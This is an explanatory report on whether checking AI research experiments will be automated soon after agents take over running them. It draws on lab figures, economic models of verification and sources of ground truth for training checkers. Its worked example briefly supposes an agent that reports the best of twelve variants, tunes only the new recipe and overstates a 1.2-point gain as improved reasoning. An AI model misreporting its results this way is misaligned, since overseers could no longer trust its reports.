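# Will checking experiments be automated soon after running them?

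## What does it mean to check an experiment, and who does it now?

AI laboratories improve their systems mostly by experiment. To test a change to how a model learns, such as a different mixture of training text, a researcher trains one copy of the model with the change and one without it, then compares the two on a test called a benchmark. Changes that seem to work may go into the next large model. Until recently people did nearly all of this work, but during 2026 AI agents took over a large share of it. An agent is a language model (a program that produces text and code) that can use a computer for hours at a time, writing files, running programs and reading the results.

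Execution means writing the code for an experiment, running it and collecting the output. Checking means deciding whether the result is correct, whether it supports the claim made for it, and whether anyone should act on it. Researchers also call this verification or scrutiny. The checker could be a colleague, a conference reviewer, a test program or a second agent.

### Four levels of checking

Checking an experiment includes jobs of very different difficulty. Suppose a laboratory asks an agent to test a change to how a small model is trained. The agent reports that the model answers 610 of 1,000 test questions correctly under the old training recipe and 622 under the new one. It concludes that the change raises the test score by 1.2 points and improves the model's reasoning.

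The lowest level of checking is reproducing the result. Someone reruns the same code with the same data and settings and checks whether the results are again 61.0 and 62.2. Training involves random choices, such as the order in which the model sees its data, which the program generates from a starting number called the seed. With the seed and a log of the original run, reproduction is close to mechanical. It catches made-up numbers, copying mistakes and results that depend on a file only the agent had. Without those records, the checker can only run something similar and may not know why the results differ. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed systems that automate parts of research and counted what their makers release. Of 24 systems that others could run, 83% came with code, but only 38% came with the seeds or execution traces that a reproduction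 needs. The sample is small, and the paper presents these rates as rough indications.

Finding errors in how the agent obtained the result is harder. The agent may have tried twenty settings for the new recipe and left the old one on its defaults, or run twelve variants and reported the best. Some of the test questions may be in the new training text, or the scoring script may mark blank answers as correct. In each case, a rerun still returns 62.2. To find the fault, the checker has to read the code and the logs and know what usually goes wrong. A script can search for overlap between training text and test questions, but it is much less obvious how to write one that detects a missing comparison.

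Even if the code is clean and the comparison fair, the checker still has to decide whether the result supports the claim, and chance is the first thing to rule out. Say the two models differ on 100 of the 1,000 questions, with only the new one right on 56 and only the old one right on 44. Those twelve extra questions account for the whole 1.2-point gain. If the change did nothing, each of the 100 questions would be equally likely to favor either model, and a split at least as uneven as 56 to 44 would occur about 27% of the time. That calculation allows only for luck with the questions. Training with another seed could also change either score, so a careful checker would ask for several training runs of each recipe. The gain may also have nothing to do with reasoning, because the new recipe may only have taught the model to put its answers in the format that the scoring script expects. Even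 then, a narrower claim might hold, that the change raises the score on this test for a model of this size.

Problems at this level also occur outside computing. Ding and colleagues cite A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that synthesized dozens of inorganic compounds. The robots had done the experiments, but others later disputed how the lab's makers had used the measurements to identify the materials.

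The last level of checking is deciding what a result is worth. Even if a gain is real and holds up over five seeds, the laboratory must still decide whether to put the change into a large training run. That decision depends on matters outside the experiment: whether gains on a small model carry over to a big one, whether the change clashes with others already in the recipe, how much computing power it would take to find out, and what else that power could be used for.

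Judging an idea's worth differs most sharply from checking whether a result reproduces in how easily people can get ground truth. Ground truth here means an answer that people can establish independently of the checker and use to score the checker's verdicts. A rerun provides it within hours. For a judgment of worth, people may have to wait months for the large run, which won't happen at all if the laboratory turns the idea down. A checker could therefore wrongly reject good ideas for a long time without anyone noticing.

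The levels do not strictly build on one another. A researcher might see the 27-in-a-hundred figure and pursue the idea anyway because a second test is easy to run. Another might accept every number in the summary and drop the idea because nobody needs 1.2 points on that benchmark. So a machine's skill at one level is fairly weak evidence of its skill at the next.

### Who executes and who checks

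OpenAI has published some of the most detailed figures on how this work is divided between people and AI agents. In *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026), the company announced that it now had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. As of mid-August, its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time, so the ratio compares hours, not useful output. Before June, the agents' total hours were lower than the people's. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was also the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025, though the company's computing power grew a good deal over the same period.

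The company wrote that people still "judge which ideas and results to pursue" and decide whether to scale up a system, stop work on it or release it. These judgments about what is worth doing leave open who reruns an experiment, looks for bugs in the scoring script, or notices that the older method was not tested fairly.

The post gives one indirect sign of human checking lower down. Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Some of those interventions must have been checks, since a person who stops an agent to correct it has found an error. Others were presumably changes of mind or answers to questions the agent could not resolve, and the count doesn't separate them from the checks.

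To sort what agents do, OpenAI borrowed a scheme from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field. In Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), the institute took its model from O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. O\*NET's own entry for computer research scientists is too coarse to be much use here; its first task is to analyze problems to develop solutions involving computers. Epoch AI therefore drew up a list of over sixty tasks for the leading AI companies and grouped them into six phases, which OpenAI summarizes as follows:

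1. Decide: what to work on, what to continue, where to allocate resources.
2. Design: research ideas and engineering specifications.
3. Build: code and datasets.
4. Run: training and evaluation runs, hardware, and serving models to users.
5. Analyze: experiments, models, deployment and outside work.
6. Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions.

Execution falls under Build and Run, while checking is spread across several phases. Run includes monitoring training runs to catch problems as they emerge and correct them, which is a form of finding errors. Whether a result supports a claim belongs to Analyze, and whether it is worth pursuing belongs to Decide, under "what to continue". Epoch AI split the tasks that call for "taste" more finely than the others because people disagree about how soon machines will do them. Its example is whether to scale up a particular training recipe,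 which is almost exactly the last question about the 1.2 points. Reproduction belongs to both Run and Analyze, since it involves rerunning an experiment for the sake of analysis.

The earlier study *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* also separates running experiments from analyzing results, based on participants' descriptions of their own jobs. The participants disagreed about how fast and how far automation would go, but when asked what machines would take over, they all focused on software engineering.

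OpenAI's data fit that expectation only in part. In January, its agents mostly produced research and infrastructure code. By August every phase had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, while high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the agents' output. A second post with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on November 18, gives success rates by type of task. Agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks monitoring a training run, 35% of tasks launching one, and 25% of tasks writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories between August and October, with 58% for analysis, 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure.

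These numbers don't fit well with the idea that machines learn to run experiments before they learn to check them. At OpenAI, agents already succeed at monitoring runs without help more than twice as often as they succeed at starting them. Monitoring is a modest kind of checking, though. The agent has to notice that a curve has gone the wrong way or that a machine has failed, and a wrong call tends to show up soon. The 58% rate for analysis is harder to interpret, because the category covers much more than judging claims and an analysis can count as finished without being right. TechRadar adds that assignments that look complete can contain mistakes that take substantial human correction.

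OpenAI made all of these measurements itself, as Fortune (2026) noted of the research-intern milestone, and nobody outside the company has repeated them. For the success rates in the September post, OpenAI had an AI classifier go through tasks for which it could find a ground-truth outcome, and left out the cases where the outcome was uncertain. It is often harder to confirm that someone was right to call a 1.2-point gain real than to confirm that a broken script was fixed. So the tasks closest to the upper levels of checking were probably left out, and an AI has already checked the rest. OpenAI also counts anyone in its research organization as a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure.

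The November figures show that agents' unaided success rate rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that part of the gain may come from changes in which tasks its researchers hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Researchers who have learned what agents do well will give them more of that work.

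Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a different measure. Infobae reports that in August Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, and that no task measured ran fully autonomously. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises. This definition closely matches the fourth step of Epoch AI's 0-to-5 scale for its list of tasks, on which the AI does most of the work and a human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". The person is largely absent only at 5. Because the definition includes a human checker, the share of work that Claude leads could rise substantially without showing whether people approve the work carefully or perfunctorily.

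METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR concluded that human researchers remain in control and that much of the speed-up comes from their using AI as a research assistant. METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. This is better evidence than a company's account of itself, but readers have limited ability to check it. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material could plausibly be read in several ways.

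OpenAI researchers disagree about how long people will keep doing the checking. Some told the company that agents still lack research taste and produce low-quality work that needs close review before anyone scales it up. Another had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for much longer, Infobae reports. OpenAI itself expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. If checking is one of those tasks, a laboratory whose agents run ever more experiments will have to find more people to judge the results, slow down, or let some results through with less scrutiny.

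A laboratory may not let a machine check results even when the machine can, and a person may go on signing off long after the signature has stopped adding anything. For this report, checking becomes automated when a laboratory starts to act on some kind of result that no person has examined. The question for each of the four levels is how long after agents take over running an experiment a person stops being the one who checks it.

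## Why might judging results stay a human strength?

Some people who are automating the running of experiments expect humans to keep judging the results, at least for a while. In Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark name "research taste and judgment" as a human comparative advantage "for now". Their examples are choosing which problems matter, deciding "which results to trust", and recognizing a dead end. Deciding which results to trust covers the first three levels of checking, and recognizing a dead end belongs to the fourth.

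The words "for now" are an important qualification, because Favaro and Clark nowhere argue that machines cannot acquire judgment. They allow that taste "might be just another AI capability", one that AI systems fail at for a time and then get good at, as they say happened with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. They sketch three futures. In the first, which they think unlikely, progress stalls, perhaps because more computing power and data cannot produce the judgment of a great researcher. In the second, which they consider most likely, machines do much of the development while people still set directions and judge results. In the third, AI systems build their own successors, and Favaro and Clark still expect people to move most of their effort into oversight and verification. But people would then be checking because someone has to watch the machines, whether or not they judge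 any better than the machines do.

One Anthropic employee quoted in the essay says the human advantage lies in "seeing the bigger picture". Another says people have ideas that the models then "implement, test and evaluate". By that account, models already do some of the checking.

### Comparative advantage in numbers

Someone can have a comparative advantage in a task while being worse at every task, because the advantage belongs to whoever gives up the least other work to do it. Suppose a researcher can finish 4 runs in a day or check 10 results, while an AI system can finish 400 runs or check 100. The researcher has the comparative advantage in checking, because each check takes the researcher the time of 0.4 runs and the AI system the time of 4.

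| | Runs a day | Checks a day | Runs given up for one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 4 | 10 | 0.4 |
| AI system | 400 | 100 | 4 |
| Same AI system, faster at checking | 400 | 2,000 | 0.2 |

The AI system checks ten times as fast as the researcher, yet the researcher has the comparative advantage in checking, because in the time each takes to do one check, the researcher could do only 0.4 runs and the AI system could do 4. If the laboratory wants every run checked, the AI system working alone can complete at most 80 checked runs a day, by spending a fifth of its time on runs and the rest on checks. Adding the researcher raises the total to just under 81 if they do runs, and to 88 if they do checks.

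The advantage in checking shifts to the AI system once it can do more than 1,000 checks a day, because each check then takes it less time than 0.4 runs. At 2,000 checks a day, the AI system completes 333 checked runs a day alone. The researcher then adds about 3.3 checked runs a day by running experiments but only 1.7 by checking, despite being no worse at either task than before.

Even while the advantage lasts, human checks alone are not enough. In the 88-run day, the AI system does 78 of the checks. If the laboratory accepted only human checks and had the AI system run experiments all day, the researcher could check only 10 of the 400 results, and checking them all would take 40 researchers. The advantage also doesn't guarantee anyone a job. The researcher's ten checks save the AI system a tenth of a day, so a laboratory that can buy that much of the system's time for less than a researcher's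 daily pay has no reason to hire a researcher to do them.

These sums assume that one check is as good as another. Researchers may also be better at checking and catch mistakes that AI systems miss, but that is a stronger claim and needs different evidence. Anthropic offers some, reporting that "large performance gaps persist" in how well Claude chooses goals. According to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI systems across the research process, such systems produce research outputs better than they verify them. Their code may run without errors but implement the wrong algorithm, and their ideas lose more of their promise than human ideas do once someone carries them out. But an AI system that checks results less well than it produces them could still check them better than a person with ten minutes to spare.

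### When running gets cheaper and checking does not

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a larger argument on a similar intuition. They expect agents to make execution so cheap that people's capacity to verify the agents' work becomes the economy's scarce resource. Their model starts with the cost to automate a task, which in the simplest version is the task's difficulty divided by the available computing power. Firms hand a task to agents once that cost drops below the human wage. Doubling computing power halves the cost of every task, so firms hand over more of them.

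The cost to verify has a different formula:

*cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback time ÷ expert's experience*

Feedback time is how long it takes to learn whether something was right, from milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches to years for a venture investment. Catalini and colleagues divide it by experience, because an expert can often foresee the outcome without waiting. They count the whole wait, not just the minutes spent reading, because whoever approved the result stays answerable until any error surfaces.

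Suppose an expert earns $100 an hour and has an experience score of 5, and the firm will spend up to $1,000 on verifying a task. Ruling out a bug that shows up within an hour costs $20. Verifying that a recipe change will improve a training run that ends in twelve weeks, or about 2,000 hours, costs $40,000, so the firm doesn't verify it. The firm will verify only tasks with a feedback time of up to 50 hours, and more computing power does not change that cutoff.

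The measurability gap is the share of tasks that agents can do more cheaply than people, minus the share that people can afford to verify. If experts can afford to verify 40% of tasks and agents can do 30%, all within that 40%, the gap is minus 10 points and people can check everything the agents do. If computing power then grows until agents can do 90% of tasks, including all those that experts can verify, the gap becomes 50 points, so half of all tasks are ones that agents can do cheaply but people can't afford to check. Catalini and colleagues define the verifiable share as the share of all tasks that agents can do cheaply and people can afford to verify. In this example it rises from 30% to 40%, and it can go no higher unless verification gets cheaper or firms raise their budgets. In the model, only this share of the agents' work adds real value. The rest uses resources and accumulates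 errors that are discovered later.

Hiring better experts may not let a budget cover more checks. If an expert with four times the experience takes a quarter of the time but is paid eight times as much per hour, each check costs twice as much.

Firms in this model also go past the ceiling, using unverified work where agents are cheap and the firm would bear little of the cost of a failure. The model therefore predicts that in many places people will stop checking before any machine is good at it, because firms will find human checks too expensive. This makes it a good argument that human checks will be scarce and valuable, but a much weaker one that people will keep making them.

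The argument for a lasting human role depends mostly on one premise, that computing power appears in the formula for the cost of automating but not in the formula for the cost of verifying. In Catalini and colleagues' model, if firms let AI systems verify, the cost of verifying becomes a fixed amount of computation divided by computing power. It then heads toward zero like any other execution cost, and the gap between the two costs closes, at least in theory. Catalini and colleagues keep the human role by also assuming that an AI checker built like the agent it checks will accept the same plausible mistakes. These correlated errors, meaning mistakes that two checkers tend to make on the same cases, act as a penalty that multiplies the speed at which agents drift away from what people intended. Catalini and colleagues take the penalty to be much larger than 1.

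The size of the penalty for correlated mistakes matters a great deal, because drift in the model is proportional to the gap times the penalty. If AI checks shrink the gap to a tenth of its size, drift falls by half with a penalty of 5 but doubles with a penalty of 20. The penalty is assumed rather than measured, and it should vary with the checker. A model from another company, or a program that reruns the code, should share fewer of the agent's blind spots than a copy of the agent does. People make correlated mistakes too, particularly when they judge an experiment from the agent's own summary.

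The definitions also pose a problem. Catalini and colleagues count any check that becomes measurable, such as passing an automated test of a piece of code, as execution. Searching the training text for benchmark questions would therefore change from verification to execution once someone wrote a script for it. Under that rule, the remaining verification stays human even if it shrinks to almost nothing, because the word covers only what machines have not learned to do yet. Catalini and colleagues do expect it to shrink and refuse to treat human oversight as permanent. They point out that experts' verdicts become training data for the systems that later replace them.

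### Slow checks are not always human checks

Feedback time is also the main theme of Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (July 2026), an article based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers. They describe ideas as abundant and easy to produce, while testing whether an idea holds up in reality remains slow and costly.

In one of Google DeepMind's own examples, tests on cells showed which drug candidates worked, without anyone having to trust the expert or the AI agent that picked them. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. He picked two candidates from the literature and his own expertise, and Co-Scientist, the company's agent for generating hypotheses, picked three. In live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs showed any benefit, while two of the agent's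 blocked the fibrosis. Five drugs are far too few to rank anyone's judgment, and a company chooses the stories it tells about its product.

Checks are slow in much of science because cells take time to grow and reactions take time to finish, which slows human and machine checkers equally. Robots can run some of these tests, and companies including Google DeepMind are investing in automated laboratories, but these suit only some fields and are expensive to build.

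Most AI experiments avoid this physical bottleneck because they run entirely on computers, which is why Google DeepMind treats mathematics and computer science as exceptions. The closest equivalent to a slow laboratory test is the large training run that would show whether a change was worth adopting, so the bottleneck affects the fourth level of checking but hardly affects the first.

In the interviews, Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead work on Co-Scientist, warns that a single invented claim on page 10 can invalidate an entire output. Catching it may take a scientist with deep expertise. In mathematics, a program can already check a formal proof, which is written so that software can verify every step. Alex Davies, who works on AI for mathematics, can imagine machines making the discoveries while mathematicians try to understand them and judge which questions are worth pursuing next.

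Cory-Wright, in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same bottleneck. He argues that scientific judgment becomes more valuable when hypotheses are easy to generate. He recommends automating checks wherever possible and keeping human oversight where judgment matters. People would then keep only the work that nobody had managed to automate, and firms will spend more on finding a substitute for human judgment as it becomes more valuable.

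### What a human checker may know

A lasting human skill must be something that people can do and machines cannot easily learn. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) make the fullest attempt to identify such a skill. They define judgment as the ability to "discern and evaluate the practical and normative significance" of how the world is or might be. It includes sensitivity to context, weighing conflicting goals, guessing at causes and drawing analogies.

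They also show where judgment enters a test that seems mechanical. A checker needs an initial belief to update on new evidence. Suppose one recipe change in ten truly helps, and the laboratory's test passes 80% of the changes that help and 5% of those that do nothing. Then 64% of the changes that pass are real improvements. If only one change in fifty truly helps, the figure falls to 25%, so the same passing result deserves much less trust. An experienced researcher who has watched many such changes succeed or fail has a feel for which case applies. A laboratory with good records could also calculate how often changes help, and a machine could then use that number.

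The harder cases involve knowledge that nobody has written down. Agrawal and colleagues draw on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge, that people know more than they can tell. They also cite Ian Hacking, who argued that people learn to distinguish a real structure from an artifact of the microscope only by doing things with it, not just by looking through it. Checking an experiment often calls for the same skill. A researcher who has trained many models may see at a glance that a score has jumped too sharply to come from learning, and look for a fault in the scoring script.

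*Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026) makes a stricter claim about social science, that a researcher who has never coded interview transcripts by hand cannot tell whether an AI system's analysis of them captures the right themes. If that is right, the human advantage depends on people continuing to do the work that agents are taking over, and it could disappear as junior researchers stop getting that practice.

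Tacit knowledge was a serious obstacle for early AI because programmers had to write down its rules. Agrawal and colleagues doubt that it stops systems that learn from examples, because a neural network can absorb patterns that nobody has put into words. Google DeepMind adds that scientists are beginning to pass some of their craft to AI agents through "skills", text files that explain how to do a task. Agrawal and colleagues assume, rather than show, that judgment across the full range of scientific tasks will stay hard for AI for about ten years, and they do not rule out that AI will eventually match human judgment.

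People who expect judging results to stay a human strength mainly cite a shortage of examples. AI does best where data are plentiful, and they think people keep an edge where data are sparse. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has listed a clear objective and enough data among the conditions for a problem that AI can help solve. The decision to put a change into a large training run meets neither condition very well. A laboratory that makes a dozen such decisions a year gets a dozen examples, and none from the ideas it turned down. The opposing argument is that developers can train checkers on cases with known answers, but such cases are scarcest here. Researchers learn from the same dozen decisions, though, so the shortage favors them only if they need fewer examples than a machine does.

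Agrawal and colleagues illustrate that ability with the ARC puzzles, in which the solver has to infer a rule from two or three examples. They report that leading models' scores on the first edition rose from about 9% in early 2024 to 87.5% by the end of that year. On a harder second edition, AI systems had reached 54.2% by January 2026, against 60% for individual people. Agrawal and colleagues still expected a gap to persist, at least across the wide range of fields in which human judgment does well. Solving puzzles is different from judging experiments, but these scores somewhat weaken the claim that people learn much better from a few cases.

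Sometimes a human checker's advantage is better information, not special skill. A colleague may have tried the same change last year and dropped it without writing anything up, or the computing budget may have shrunk that morning. Such facts matter most for judging what a result is worth. The advantage lasts only as long as the agent lacks these facts, and a laboratory can give its agents access to its old notebooks and planning documents. AI systems may be better than people at finding errors. Ding and colleagues describe polished AI-written papers whose faults showed only in the code and logs, and an AI system can read far more of both than a person can.

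### Who answers for the result

The argument from responsibility would still hold even if machines became better than people at judging results. *Research with AI Agents* (2026), which takes many of its examples from medicine, holds that researchers must vouch for the correctness of their results to protect the public from false findings. It draws on Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's argument that assigning responsibility creates an incentive. A pathologist who has to answer for a wrong diagnosis has a reason to look hard for the mistake, but an AI system has no license or reputation to lose.

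This argument is about accountability and doesn't establish whether the accountable person can judge the results. Even according to the same paper, people can check AI results "only to a very limited extent", so a researcher would take the blame for errors but be unable to prevent most of them.

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) tries to make the position workable by separating the two roles. The human owns the research questions, the claims and the conditions for accepting a result, along with every decision that changes what the work claims. That person does not need to write code or proofs. Software tools check the individual pieces of work, and an auditor, which may itself be an AI system working with restricted inputs, examines whether each piece addresses the claim as stated. Four decisions go back to the human:

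1. setting the goal, the claims and the acceptance conditions at the start;
2. reviewing how the AI has interpreted any ambiguous claim;
3. ruling on each open deviation between the claim and the work;
4. confirming doubtful entries in the record of who decided what.

The researcher might state beforehand that the 1.2-point gain counts as an improvement only if it holds over five seeds and on a second reasoning test. The AI system would do the runs, and the auditor would ask whether either test measures reasoning. If the gain held on one test and disappeared on the other, the researcher would decide whether to narrow the claim or drop it. The researcher would have little work to do per experiment, and machines would do most of the first three levels of checking.

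Responsibility can also move away from individual people. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to hire expert verifiers where failure is expensive for the firm itself, as in health care, finance and defense, because liability makes firms willing to spend more on each check. They also expect companies to start selling results with a guarantee, so that the seller pays if an agent gets something wrong. Such a company needs enough capital to cover its losses and a good estimate of how often its agents fail. It could then guarantee a result that no person had read.

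A laboratory is then likely to check its experiments more carefully when its own mistakes would hurt it. If it wrongly trusts a result showing a gain in training, it wastes its own computing power, so it has good reason to find the error. If it wrongly trusts a test showing that a model is safe to release, much of the harm may fall on other people. Catalini and colleagues' model implies that the laboratory will spend less on checking the safety test than those people would want.

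## Why might checking be automated soon after execution?

People who expect machines to take over checking early reason from how developers train AI systems. Their argument needs four premises, and they rarely state all of them:

1. AI systems get good at a task when they can practice it many times and a program can score every attempt.
2. Judging a result takes less work than producing it.
3. Developers can score a checker's verdicts, so a checker can practice as well.
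4. Once execution is cheap, slow checking holds a laboratory back, which gives it a strong reason to automate checking.

The premise about scoring verdicts gets the least attention, and it holds much better at some levels of checking than at others.

### Practice needs a score

Developers teach models many skills by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model so that whatever earned a high score becomes more likely. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, argues that anyone who can verify solutions to a task can also build a training environment for it. From this he gets what he calls verifier's law: the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He ties verifiability to five conditions:

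1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: verifying a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: a system can verify many solutions at once.
4. Low noise: the score closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem from worse to better.

Most benchmarks fail the last condition because each answer is either right or wrong, but Wei notes that averaging over many questions still gives a smooth score. He expects that within the next few years AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions.

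Andrej Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, writes that an AI system can practice a task only if the environment is resettable (the system can start a new attempt), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automated process can score each one). He adds that AI can get better at tasks that fail these conditions only if skills happen to carry over from other training, or by weaker methods such as imitating people.

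Running an experiment often meets these conditions. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks Claude to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The speedup depends on how much slack the starting code has, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speedup. But the task is the same for each model, so the gains are still an example of how much models can improve by practicing against a clear score.

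People can also make a task easier to verify by doing work in advance, which Wei calls front-loading. An answer key makes a competition math problem trivial to grade, and enough test cases make a program quick to grade. To train a checker of experiments, a laboratory would need something like an answer key for the checker's verdicts.

### Is judging easier than producing?

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, gave the second premise its best-known form, that evaluation is easier than generation. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) is about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, but it also lists other areas where he thought the principle held. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play, and shoppers can compare two phones they could not build. Employers judge their staff in a small fraction of the time the staff spend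 working.

His most relevant example is academic research. He estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while its four reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. When the conference had separate committees judge the same papers, the committees agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions.

Leike also gave exceptions to the principle. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than recognizing that a file contains one. He considered the other cases strong evidence that the principle holds for alignment research, but did not claim to have shown that it does. Wei also says that some claims take far longer to verify than to make. For example, proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment, but finding out whether it is good for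 people would take years.

Leike hoped researchers could hand the production of research to AI systems and spend their own time evaluating it with AI assistance. If he is right, human checkers can get through a lot more work, but predicting that machines will do the checking themselves requires a further argument.

### The verdicts need scoring too

If machines learn whatever people can score, and results are easier to judge than to produce, then execution should be easy for machines to learn. It does not follow that they will learn to judge. For example, Claude got better at speeding up training code because a clock and a set of correctness tests scored every attempt. Those tests existed before Claude practiced, so in that task checking was automated before execution.

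The relevant experiments here have no such test. One example is the experiment behind the agent's claim that a new recipe gained 1.2 points and improved the model's reasoning. To train a checker for such claims, developers need correct answers to compare its verdicts against.

Easy judging helps a little here, because it makes known answers faster to collect. If an expert can settle a claim in ten minutes, a thousand scored verdicts take about 170 hours of expert time. If each one takes two working days, they take 16,000 hours, or about eight years of one person's work. But expert verdicts are useful for training only if they are usually right, and quick verdicts can be wrong.

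### Where known answers come from

Developers have four main sources of ground truth for training a checker, and each suits different levels of checking.

| Source | What developers compare the verdict with | What it can train |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | The fault they inserted | Finding errors, and spotting some overstated claims |
| Known replications | Whether the result held when someone repeated the experiment | Reproducing results, and judging whether they support the claim |
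| Later outcomes | What happened after people acted on the result | Finding errors that cause damage, and judging worth |
| Expert labels | The verdicts of qualified people | Any level, but with the noisiest scores |

Planted errors come closest to meeting Wei's conditions. A developer could copy the comparison of the two training recipes a hundred times and plant errors in half of the copies, such as test questions mixed into the training text or a scoring script that accepts blank answers. Because the developer keeps a list of the errors, a program can score the checker's findings in seconds. A checker that flags every copy would lose points on the ones without errors. Leike described a related method in 2022, called targeted perturbations, in which researchers deliberately make a model's answers better or worse, then measure how accurately and quickly people can tell the difference with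 various kinds of AI help.

A checker trained on planted errors learns to find the faults its developers thought of. It may also learn to recognize signs of tampering, such as a line of code in a different style from the lines around it. If one in ten of the undamaged copies contains a real fault that nobody noticed, the checker also loses points for finding it.

Developers can also plant overstated conclusions, for example by changing "raises the score on this test" to "improves reasoning", which extends the method to checking whether a result supports its claim. They mostly can't use it for judging how valuable a result is, because they would have to know an idea's value before planting it.

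Replications provide a different kind of answer to train a checker on. The developer shows the checker only the original study and asks whether the result will hold up. The political scientist Ryan Briggs writes in *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research* that published significant estimates are roughly three times as large as replication estimates. A checker could therefore do quite well by dividing every estimate by three, without learning to tell a sound study from a weak one. Developers would have to reward it for identifying which results hold up.

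AI laboratories can run replications whenever they need them. Repeating the 1.2-point comparison with five new seeds for each recipe takes ten small training runs. At $200 a run, finding out whether one result replicates costs $2,000. Doing this for a thousand results costs $2 million, which a large AI company can easily afford. Running both models on a second reasoning test would also show whether the claim about reasoning holds up. So it seems AI could be trained to do much of the third level of checking in AI research, and at a lower cost than in fields where replications require new subjects.

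A checker can be scored on real mistakes that later came to light. Anthropic tested whether its automated code reviewer would have caught the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. It found that reviewing every code change would have caught about a third of them before they reached users. Incidents make good ground truth because something broke and engineers traced the cause. But they leave out bugs that did no visible damage, and a catch rate has to be read alongside false alarms, because a reviewer that flagged every change would have caught all of the bugs.

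Anthropic also used outcomes to test something closer to research judgment. It picked 129 moments from real working sessions when a researcher had started on a detour. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, decided whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred the step from Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. By April 2026, it preferred the step from Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

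Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, which makes the researcher easier to beat. To check the judge, it repeated the test at 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This is some evidence that the judge does not simply favor suggestions from other models. Another weakness, which is harder to fix, is that the session shows only the result of the researcher's step. Nobody carried out the model's suggestion, so the judge had to guess how it would have gone.

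The same gap affects any checker that decides which ideas to pursue, since a rejected idea produces no outcome. A laboratory can narrow the gap by testing some of the rejected ideas anyway. Suppose a checker rejects 200 ideas in a year and the laboratory tests ten of them, picked at random. If a quarter of the 200 were good, all ten tests would still fail about 5% of the time. Ten failures would therefore be fair evidence that fewer than a quarter of the rejected ideas were good, but almost no evidence about whether a twentieth were. Training a checker would require many more tests than this rough audit.

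For everything else, we are left with expert labels. The 77% agreement between NeurIPS committees is less encouraging than Leike suggests. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, the two would still agree on 62.5% of them, so 77% is only modestly better than chance. If every paper has a right answer, and the committees err equally often and independently, then 77% agreement means that each committee is right about 87% of the time. A perfect checker scored against one committee would therefore be marked wrong on about 13 papers in every 100. Training on such labels rewards a checker for copying the committee's habits, and past a certain point the score cannot distinguish a checker that is better than the experts from one that is worse.

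These sources support early automation at the lower levels. Developers can produce almost unlimited known answers for error-finding, and they can produce them for many questions about claims with moderate effort. For judgments of worth, they depend on a few outcomes and on experts who disagree.

### Is verification easier in general?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects that the intuition behind Leike's principle comes from a biased sample. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in the class NP are hard to solve, and people infer from this that verifying is easier than solving. But NP contains, roughly speaking, only problems whose solutions a computer can verify quickly, so this supports only the weaker conclusion that verifying is easier than solving when verifying is easy.

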